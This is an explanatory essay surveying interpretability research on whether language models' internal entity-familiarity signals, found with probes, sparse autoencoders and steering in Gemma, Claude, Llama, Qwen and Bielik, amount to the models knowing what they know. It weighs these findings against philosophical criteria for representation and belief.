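# Whether causal control of behavior makes an internal signal the model's own knowledge state

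## What it would mean for a model to know that it knows

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. In people, it includes judging whether one knows an answer before trying to give it. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied the word to language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed that research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the word for language models.

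Chat models sometimes decline a factual question because they lack the information, and sometimes make up an answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Inside some models, researchers have found signals that differ between names the model recognises and names it does not. Changing such a signal can switch the model from declining to answering, or the reverse. The signal might be the model's own awareness of what it knows, or a cue inside the model that an outside observer could read equally well.

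### Reading and changing what happens inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Researchers studying names usually take the hidden state at the last token of the name, because by then the model has processed the whole name.

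A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. For example, they might collect the hidden states for a few thousand sentences already labeled true or false, and fit a formula that turns each vector into a probability that the sentence is true. The probe is not part of the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

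With a probe, the researcher picks the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a neural network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the hidden state, each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes most of the a's to zero. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents tend to be active for one kind of content each. Researchers identify that content by reading the text that activates the latent.

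Steering means adding a chosen vector d to the hidden state x while the model runs, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength. Researchers then observe the effect on the model's output. Steering can show that the hidden state affects behavior because it changes that state, while a probe only reads it.

Much of this work reports a statistic called AUROC. For a score that should be high on questions a model can answer and low on the others, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score that gave 2% to every answerable question and 1% to every other question would have a perfect AUROC but be useless as a probability.

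### First-order and second-order knowledge

First-order knowledge, in a language model, is a fact the model has stored and can recall, such as the birth year of the basketball player LeBron James. Second-order knowledge is the model's knowledge that it has that fact, or that it has no such fact about some other player. People often have one without the other. A student may be sure she has forgotten a date and then pick it out at once from a list of four. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models, too, sometimes claim knowledge they lack and disclaim knowledge they have. In psychology, a feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that she could produce or recognise an answer that has not yet come to mind. Even in people, such judgments can rest on cues like familiarity.

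Some philosophers have thought that anyone who has first-order knowledge also has second-order knowledge. The KK principle holds that if one knows that p, one knows that one knows it (Kp → KKp). Jaakko Hintikka defended it in 1962, in the book that developed one of the first formal logics of knowledge. According to the reconstruction in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, Hintikka had in mind a very demanding concept of knowledge, which requires evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing. Evidence that left open the possibility that one does not know would fall short, since further inquiry might then reveal that one does not know, which would be a reason to stop believing.

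The best-known objection to the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, and relies on the limits of what we can tell apart. In an example from Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. Suppose the hand points to 20 and she cannot distinguish positions four minutes apart or less. She knows that the hand is not at 25. But for all she can tell it is at 22, and if it were at 22, she could not rule out 25. So she does not know that she knows it is not at 25. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, replies that such limits apply to what the observer can learn from one inexact look, and need not apply to everything she knows.

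We can ask whether language models know that they know after settling very little of this dispute. Hintikka's argument applies to an idealised concept of knowledge, and a birth year stored in a system that also makes up birth years hardly meets that standard. On a weaker view, knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process, and a knower may be unaware that the process is reliable. A model could therefore have a lot of first-order knowledge without any second-order knowledge, so we need experiments to find out whether it knows that it knows.

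### What prediction left open

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early attempt from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked their models trivia questions, sampled thirty answers to each, and counted how many were right. They then gave each model an extra output, P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and trained the model to predict its own success from the question alone. For the largest model, P(IK) separated the new trivia questions that the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18% when the question appeared on its own and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before it.

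That looks like a model knowing what it knows, but Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model might instead have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. Similarly, a regular quiz-goer can guess which questions will defeat a stranger without access to the stranger's memory.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects more than a question's general difficulty. It compared two models with the same architecture but different training text, using only questions that one could answer and the other could not. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions only it could answer and 0.408 to those only model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. If the scores reflected general difficulty alone,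 both models should have scored the same set of questions higher. Each scored its own set higher, so P(IK) did carry some information specific to each model, though the gap was only about six percentage points.

Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted B's successes better than Model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's successes equally well.

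Later results give less support to the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own answers and each other's were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, so being the stronger model mattered more than having given the answer.

Even a score that predicts success perfectly can play no part in the model's decision to answer or decline. P(IK), for example, was added for the experiment, and the model did not use it to produce its ordinary answers.

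### Two descriptions of one refusal

The familiarity signals that researchers found later do play such a role. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. In one case, a user asks for the birth date of a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. A latent that responds to unrecognised names activates, and the model declines to answer. Steering these signals can make the model invent an answer about Brown or decline a question about a famous player.

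On one description, the model is aware that it does not know. The signal means something like "I have no birth date for this person", and the model abstains for that reason, just as an honest witness declines to describe a car because she knows she never saw it.

On the rival description, the internal state is only a cue for an apology. Something about the name, perhaps just its rarity in the training text, puts the model into that state, and chat training has taught the model to apologize when it is in states of that kind. The state correlates with not knowing, because a model has usually stored little about people whose names rarely appear in its training text, but nothing in the model represents its own ignorance. Similarly, a doorman who turns away everyone whose name sounds unfamiliar will, on most evenings, turn away nearly the same people as a colleague who checks the guest list.

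Both descriptions predict the refusal. They also predict that steering will work, since an awareness and a cue can each cause the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues wrote only that the signals suggest models "might have self-knowledge".

One early hint in favor of the cue comes from a previous case study by Lindsey and colleagues. Lindsey reports that the mechanism for "do I know this entity?" seemed to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the entity. A model built like that could answer questions about its knowledge without inspecting what it has stored. The hint is weak because a separate mechanism might still track the stored facts accurately.

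### Criteria for telling them apart

Accounts of introspection in people and in models suggest five criteria that could help to decide between the descriptions.

The steering results most directly address the criterion of control over answering. A signal meets this criterion if changing the signal changes whether the model answers or abstains, a role known as gating. The criterion matters because a state that doesn't affect what the model does looks more like information for researchers than knowledge that the model itself has.

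Counterfactual sensitivity requires that the signal would have been different if the stored facts had been different, with the question held fixed. If a model learns an obscure player's birth year, its signal of ignorance about that year should weaken, even though the question is the same. Without this sensitivity, the signal could still indicate ignorance after the model had learned the answer. Lindsey sets a similar requirement for a model's self-descriptions, called grounding, under which a description would have changed if the internal state had been different.

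A person who realises she does not know something can admit it, lower her bet, or look the answer up. Integration means that the signal is available to many such processes. It matters because a state tied to a single response looks more like a reflex than knowledge. Refusals alone cannot establish integration, so Ferrando and colleagues separately tested whether their signals affect the model's answer when someone asks if it is sure it knows a name. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, sets self-reports aside and tests whether models can strategically use what they know about their internal states.

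Privileged access is a way of finding out about one's own state that others do not have. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others must rely on your face, your words or some measurement. Privileged access matters for a model because, without it, the model's claims about itself could be guesses that a well-informed observer could also make.

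How much to require of the model is less clear, because it depends on what the bystander may use. Aoki and colleagues imagine a bystander who sees only the model's input and output text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) drops that restriction and requires the model's process to be more reliable than any process available to a bystander for the same computation or less. A familiarity signal could pass the first test and fail the second if a probe on the hidden state is as reliable as the model and takes no more computation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that some philosophers give privileged access a smaller role even in human introspection.

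The last criterion is that the signal be about the model itself, because second-order knowledge is knowledge about the model's own knowledge. "I have nothing stored about this person" is a claim about the model, but it is usually true together with "This name is rare," which is a claim about the world. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its internal state passes a threshold. It could detect tampering reliably, and through a direct causal path, without monitoring its own state as such. They therefore treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. Similarly, a familiarity signal could be hidden from outsiders and determine whether the model answers, yet represent only that a name is rare.

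## How recognising a name decides whether a model answers

Ferrando and colleagues presented evidence at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference that a familiarity signal controls whether a model answers. They first studied versions of Gemma 2 with about two billion and nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They then repeated much of the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Finding the latents

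The researchers first sorted names into known and unknown for each model. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a movie's director. Base models, which have not yet had chat training, completed sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded names for which the model got exactly one right.

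These labels are rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess a city's country from the look of its name, and it can know a lot about a player and still miss the tested attributes. But the method only needed two groups that differed clearly overall.

The next step was to take the hidden state at the last token of each name, at every layer, and use a sparse autoencoder to see which latents were active. Each latent got a separation score:

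separation score for known names = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f(known) is the fraction of known names on which the latent is active, and f(unknown) is the same fraction for unknown names. A latent that is active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players scores 0.75. For latents that mark unknown names, the score is f(unknown) − f(known).

A latent might separate players well but be useless for songs, so the researchers scored each latent separately on the four types of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, because such a latent is not specific to names.

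The selected latents in Gemma 2 2B are sensitive to small changes in a name. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", on the movie "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The latents are also often wrong. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity latent was active 53% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity latent was active on 6% of the titles in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

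The best latents are in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off. This is probably because a name usually spans several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can recognise the name. "Michael" alone could refer to a famous player or an unknown person. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in the early layers, which move information between tokens, merge the parts of a name into its last token.

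Token predictability explains very little of the latents' activation, even though the second half of a famous title is easy to guess from the first. Ferrando and colleagues used ordinary web text to measure the correlation between each latent's activation in Gemma 2 2B and the probability the model had given to the token. It was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. This doesn't rule out an effect of how often the name appeared in the training data, which token probability doesn't directly measure.

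### Steering towards refusal and away from it

The latents come from a base model, whose training gives it little tendency to refuse. The chat version of Gemma 2 does refuse, partly because Google tried to reduce hallucinations by including training examples that encourage refusals. Ferrando and colleagues wanted to know whether chat training had connected refusal to a signal already present in the base model.

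The researchers asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and used string matching to count responses containing phrases like "I don't have access to real-time information". They then steered the model with the chosen latent at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Raising the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types of entity. Raising the known-entity latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly. The researchers compared these results with the average for ten random latents, added at the same layer and strength, because steering this strongly might disrupt the model whatever the direction.

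They also tried taking the signal away. If d is the latent's direction, written as a row vector of length one, and W is a matrix of weights through which some part of the model writes to the hidden state, the edit is:

W(new) = W − W dᵀ d

This removes the part of the matrix's output that points along d. Once every such matrix is edited this way, no part of the model can write along d. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the direction contributes to refusal in ordinary use as well as under steering.

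Gemma 2 2B does not know of a player called Leo Barnhorst, and its answers about his birthplace changed as the steering strength increased. Without steering, it said he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player. At 700, it produced a stray question mark and then asked for the correct spelling of his name.

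In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the effects were similar but weaker. Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also steered it on questions about known entities. Raising the unknown-entity latent increased refusals, and removing its direction from the weights reduced them, but raising the known-entity latent did not make Llama refuse less. In both families, causing a refusal was much easier than preventing one.

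In the conference proceedings, Ferrando and colleagues state their conclusion without the "might": the finding "shows that models can have self-knowledge".

### The effect on recall

The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts about a name. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the name into its last token, as above, and later heads then carry attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors".

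Ferrando and colleagues located these heads with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a known name, saved part of its internal state, and inserted that part into a run with an unknown name. If the prediction moved towards the known entity's attribute, that part of the state carried the relevant information. Two heads, in layers 18 and 20, mattered for every entity type, and both attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

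When the researchers raised the unknown-entity latent at the last token of a known name, the later heads attended to the name less. When they raised the known-entity latent on an unknown name, the heads attended to it more. They then compared these effects with those of ten random latents, using much weaker steering than in the refusal experiment. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent worked much better.

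An unfamiliar name may both make an apology more likely and weaken the retrieval of any fact that might have competed with the apology.

However, more attention to a name does not necessarily produce a better answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the known-entity latent on 500 things that have both a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. Gemma 2 2B answered 11.2 percentage points more of the questions correctly when they used the common name, which also raised the latent's value. Copying that value into the rare-name prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, when it should have raised accuracy if the latent had caused the improvement. Copying the whole hidden state from the same place raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so that state contained nearly all of the advantage, but in something other than this latent.

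### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the decision to answer or refuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their study produced the early hint that Claude recognises names separately from retrieving facts about them.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation in a more readable form. This network has 30 million units called features, which play much the same role as latents. For a given prompt, the researchers could graph which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the imitation, so they changed the corresponding features in Claude itself to see whether the predicted effects appeared. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts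 they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

One of those cases concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When Claude was given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "pickleball". That is reasonable for a system that predicts text, since a sport nearly always follows those words. When a user asked the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

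In the graph for that apology, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and pushes it towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are activated mostly by the format of the conversation, through direct input from features that are active on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant. "Unknown name" features also help activate them, and the tokens of the name together with a general feature for first names are enough to activate the "unknown name" features. Refusal therefore seems to be the model's default, as does treating a name as unfamiliar.

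Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features that are active by default. As expected, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive on this prompt, and Claude answered "Basketball".

The researchers then activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the sport. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, Claude refused through much the same circuit. In that case, the effect of activating the "known answer" features grew steadily with the strength of the activation. The same features were weakly active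 when Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

On this account, Claude never has to detect that it lacks a fact about Batkin. It refuses by default, and nothing about the name stops the refusal. This matters for the question of second-order knowledge, because Claude could say "I don't know" just because it didn't recognise the name, without separately finding that the fact is missing. A first name and a few unremarkable tokens are enough to activate the "unknown name" features, so their activation may not be such a finding either.

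It is less clear whether Gemma works the same way. In Claude, activating the features for known entities was enough to turn a refusal into an invented answer. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues got the same result with the nonexistent player Wilson Brown, but across their 100 questions the known-entity latent had little effect. The methods may explain part of the difference. The graphs for Claude take the model's attention patterns as given, so they would not show a signal that worked by drawing attention away from a name, as in Gemma.

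### How strong the interventions were

Some interventions in Claude did not work as the circuit predicts. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse, possibly because the features for Jordan were still suppressing the "can't answer" group, but Lindsey and colleagues list the result as unexpected. They also had to push features far beyond their activations on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and they conclude that the circuit captures only part of the mechanism.

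The steering in Gemma was also extreme. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Che and Li measured its effect on the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's value at the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 without steering. Steering raised it to about 118.

Che and Li first repeated the published experiment at the lower end of its range of steering strengths. Abstention rose from 33% to 79% of 400 questions, a large effect but some way short of the near-total refusal in the original. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Che and Li used a language model as the judge and counted a response as abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. The original string matching would have counted 92% of the same steered responses as refusals.

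They then set the latent to chosen values, only at the last token of the name. On a fresh set of 400 questions about unknown entities, Gemma abstained 37.0% of the time without intervention. Abstention was 38.5% when the latent was set to a high but natural value, near the top 5% of what it reaches without intervention, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It was 49.0% at the extreme value used in the published steering.

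That 12-point rise compares with a 46-point rise in the repeated experiment, although the latent reached about the same value at the name in both. The repeated experiment also added the vector to every later token up to the end of the prompt, so most of the published effect seems to depend on changing the tokens after the name, where the model is about to begin its reply. Adding the vector there may have more to do with starting an apology than with recognising the name.

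Che and Li also swapped each latent's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the questions about unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity latent's values from those questions to the matched questions about known entities reproduced about 12% of that difference, and copying them the other way removed about 7%. For the known-entity latent, the figures were 5% and 20%. All four effects were small enough to be due to chance.

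That leaves open whether the latents miss the signal or the signal itself has little effect. Che and Li averaged the hidden states for known names and for unknown names, took the difference between the two averages as a single direction, and swapped values along it between paired known and unknown names. In Gemma, giving unknown names the values from their known partners removed 61% of the difference in abstention, while the opposite swap reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first swap removed only 7% of the difference, while the opposite swap reproduced 89%. Familiarity can therefore affect abstention at the strengths that occur naturally, but the two published latents carry only a small part of the signal. In Llama, other parts of the model may be able to compensate when the signal along this direction is removed.

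In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different latent. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. In layer 22 they found a latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to fifty times changed no refusals. One possible reason is that the latent comes after the two heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified as retrieving attributes, which are in layers 18 and 20.

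A direction built from the model's output vocabulary, pointing towards words like "cannot" and away from words like "Yes", did produce refusals. It lay at about 83 degrees to a direction that separated invented names from real ones, so the two overlapped little. Galeone and colleagues measured almost exactly the same angle in the base model, before any chat training. That fits the idea that a model can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before it learns to act on the difference.

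### Other models and other defaults

Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, reported replicating the familiarity signal itself in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model with 27 billion parameters that was trained to reason. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, about as well as an ordinary probe. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

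The control carried over less well. Steering with the single latent did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Switching off 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, made the model confabulate, and the effect was much larger than that of switching off 200 random latents. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to zero. Because so few answers were correct to begin with, the test had little room to show that an intervention could protect them. Vicentino concluded that the latents belong to a circuit that can induce hallucination but do not offer a way to make refusals more accurate.

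Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, challenged the idea that refusal is the default. The study used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some had well-known answers, some had obscure answers that were probably in the training data, and some concerned events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, declined 147 questions, all about events after its cutoff. It answered all the earlier questions but got more than half of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony.

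Nearly all the questions about recent events mention a year, and Kazei concluded that the year apparently triggers the refusals. Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default. A search through 32,768 sparse autoencoder latents found several linked to refusal, but none that marked a made-up answer. On this evidence, the model has no general signal that it is about to make something up, although the search covered only one layer and the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation there.

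Other small models behaved differently on the same questions. Of the questions about recent events that each model did not answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Kazei suggests that the default depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, but the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent.

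Kazei groups Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B with Claude 3.5 Haiku as models that refuse by default, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers traced the default through a circuit in Claude. For Llama, the evidence is a high refusal rate, but a model that had learned to refuse whenever it saw a recent year would also refuse often. Without intervention, Gemma 2 2B declined only 33% and 37% of the questions about unknown entities in Che and Li's two samples.

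Even when steering produces refusals, its effect may be shallow. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B at the last token of the prompt on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the hidden state, 97% of the replies opened with typical refusal wording, such as the "As" of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. When Kazei forced the model to begin with the same opening words without changing the hidden state, about a third of the replies were also refusals.

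## What a steering experiment can establish about a signal

In steering experiments, changing some of the signals that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names changes whether the model answers. This is evidence that those signals are not just by-products that an observer can read but the model doesn't use. Many philosophers and interpretability researchers hold that a correlate with such a causal role is a representation, an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. If they are right, some models represent something about the names they read, though "I don't know this person" is only one candidate for what they represent.

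### Three conditions for a representation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them for any system that performs a task:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
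- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could be wrong about the property.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns each condition into a test. Here h(x) is the hidden state on an input x, and Z is the property. The state meets the information condition if the mutual information I(h(x); Z), a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is high enough for a probe to predict Z. It meets the use condition if removing the information about Z from h(x) makes the model worse at its task. The test for misrepresentation is whether copying information about Z from another input into h(x) makes the model more likely to treat x as having Z.

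The familiarity signals in Gemma 2 do fairly well on these tests. The latents carry information about whether the model knows a name, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights makes it decline fewer questions that it can't answer. Steering can also make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist, as if it knew him.

Geiger and colleagues use a small circuit to show how a causal role can give a state its content. The circuit takes two pairs of pictures and classifies the pairs as alike if both match or neither does. One unit compares the pictures in the first pair, another compares those in the second, and the output compares the two results. If the second pair shows two smiling faces and someone forces its unit to the value for "different", the circuit gives the wrong answer. That unit represents whether the two faces match, because the circuit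 succeeds only when the unit has the correct value.

The conclusion is secure because Geiger and colleagues stipulate the circuit's task and what its inputs and outputs mean. For a chat model, we know that a name goes in and an apology comes out, but it is less clear what task the apology serves. The task might be to avoid false answers, to avoid talking about obscure people, or just to reproduce the apologies in the training examples.

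Errors don't settle what a signal represents either. A network might behave almost exactly like the circuit but treat one mismatched pair as a match. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair, but a slightly more complicated circuit, with a unit for "matching, or this one odd pair", describes the network perfectly, with no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require some reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description.

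We also can't count a familiarity signal's errors until we have decided what it represents. Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity latent, for example, was active on only about half of the songs released after the model's training data ended. It missed almost half of them if it represents that the model doesn't know a song, but it may have missed none if it represents that a title looks unlike those in the training data.

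*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition as unnecessary and objects to defining representation relative to a task. Under Harding's conditions, a state could represent familiarity while the model answers questions about a person but not while it translates a sentence containing the same name. This dependence on the task makes it harder to say in general what the state represents.

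### What a belief would have to do

If a model believes that it lacks a fact, the internal state representing that belief should do more than change the output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, which a state can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that the state be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires that it be logically consistent and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Uniformity requires that it work the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use requires that the model rely on the state in a way appropriate for a belief.

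A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

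To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. Gibberish would also show a causal effect, but it wouldn't be evidence of a belief, because the change in the model's answer has to make sense given the belief.

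A belief produces no particular behavior on its own. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think a thorough test of use requires a better understanding of how the model combines its beliefs with everything else.

The refusal experiments test only one behavior, declining to answer. They are good evidence that the model uses the signal in Harding's sense, but much weaker evidence that it uses the signal as a belief.

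### A familiarity signal without refusals

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate information a system could use from information it does use. Information is usable if it bears on the system's goals and is in a format that later parts of the system could read. Researchers often test the format with a simple linear probe. Information is used only if it affects later processing or behavior. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models between the step from input to representation (x → emb(x)) and the step from representation to output (emb(x) → y).

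*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. The test set had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). The prompts asked in Polish who or what each name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer.

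Brzezinka took measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One was how concentrated the activity was within a layer. If aᵢ is the activity of unit i, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and the concentration is Σᵢ pᵢ². This equals 1 if one unit has all the activity and 1/n if n units share it equally. The better of this and a related entropy measure separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and every kind of name. Famous and obscure names were just as easy to separate, so the oddness of invented names alone can't explain the result. It did play some part, because the measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

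Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each athlete from each model, 2,520 in total, and had another language model classify them. It classified two as refusals, both from the largest model, and one as hedged. The rest were confident statements, including biographies of athletes who do not exist.

The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but a model could still refuse. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. Some of those seven refusals may have been appropriate, because Gemma gave consistently correct answers about only seven of the famous athletes, and the ones it refused to answer about tended to be less familiar to it, judging by its internal activity.

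Bielik's activity separated famous from invented names slightly better on average than Gemma's did. If information were the only criterion, Bielik would seem to know the limits of its knowledge at least as well as Gemma does. The use condition distinguishes the two models, because Gemma's refusals follow its familiarity signal and Bielik almost never refuses.

Bielik's signal may still affect its answers, because the audit shows only that the signal rarely leads to a refusal. In Gemma 2, familiarity also changes how strongly the model attends to a name while retrieving facts. A similar effect in Bielik could shape the invented biographies without producing refusals. Researchers would have to steer Bielik and examine the content of its answers to find out.

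An engineer could also use the signal from outside the model, by reading it with a probe and sending questions about unfamiliar names to a search engine. Baker and colleagues allow that the user of a representation may be a third party. In this case, the engineer's software would act on the information, not Bielik.

### Steering Gemma-4-12B

A follow-up steering experiment in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) directly tested whether Gemma-4-12B uses its familiarity signal. The familiarity direction was the average hidden state for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, at layer 30 of the model's 48 layers. A separate refusal direction, at layer 44, was the average for unfamiliar athletes the model declined to describe minus the average for those it described anyway. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine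 of −0.14.

Brzezinka steered the model by adding α · rms(h) · d to the hidden state h, where d is a unit vector and rms(h) is the length of h divided by √3840, since h has 3,840 entries. The added vector is about 13% as long as the hidden state at α = 8 and about 39% at α = 24. This is much weaker than the original steering of Gemma 2, but Brzezinka added the vector at every token, including those in the reply.

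The effects were large in both directions:

| Athletes | Direction | α | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Familiarity | −24 | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure and invented | Familiarity | +8 | 73% | 0% |
| Obscure and invented | Refusal | −12 | 73% | 36% |

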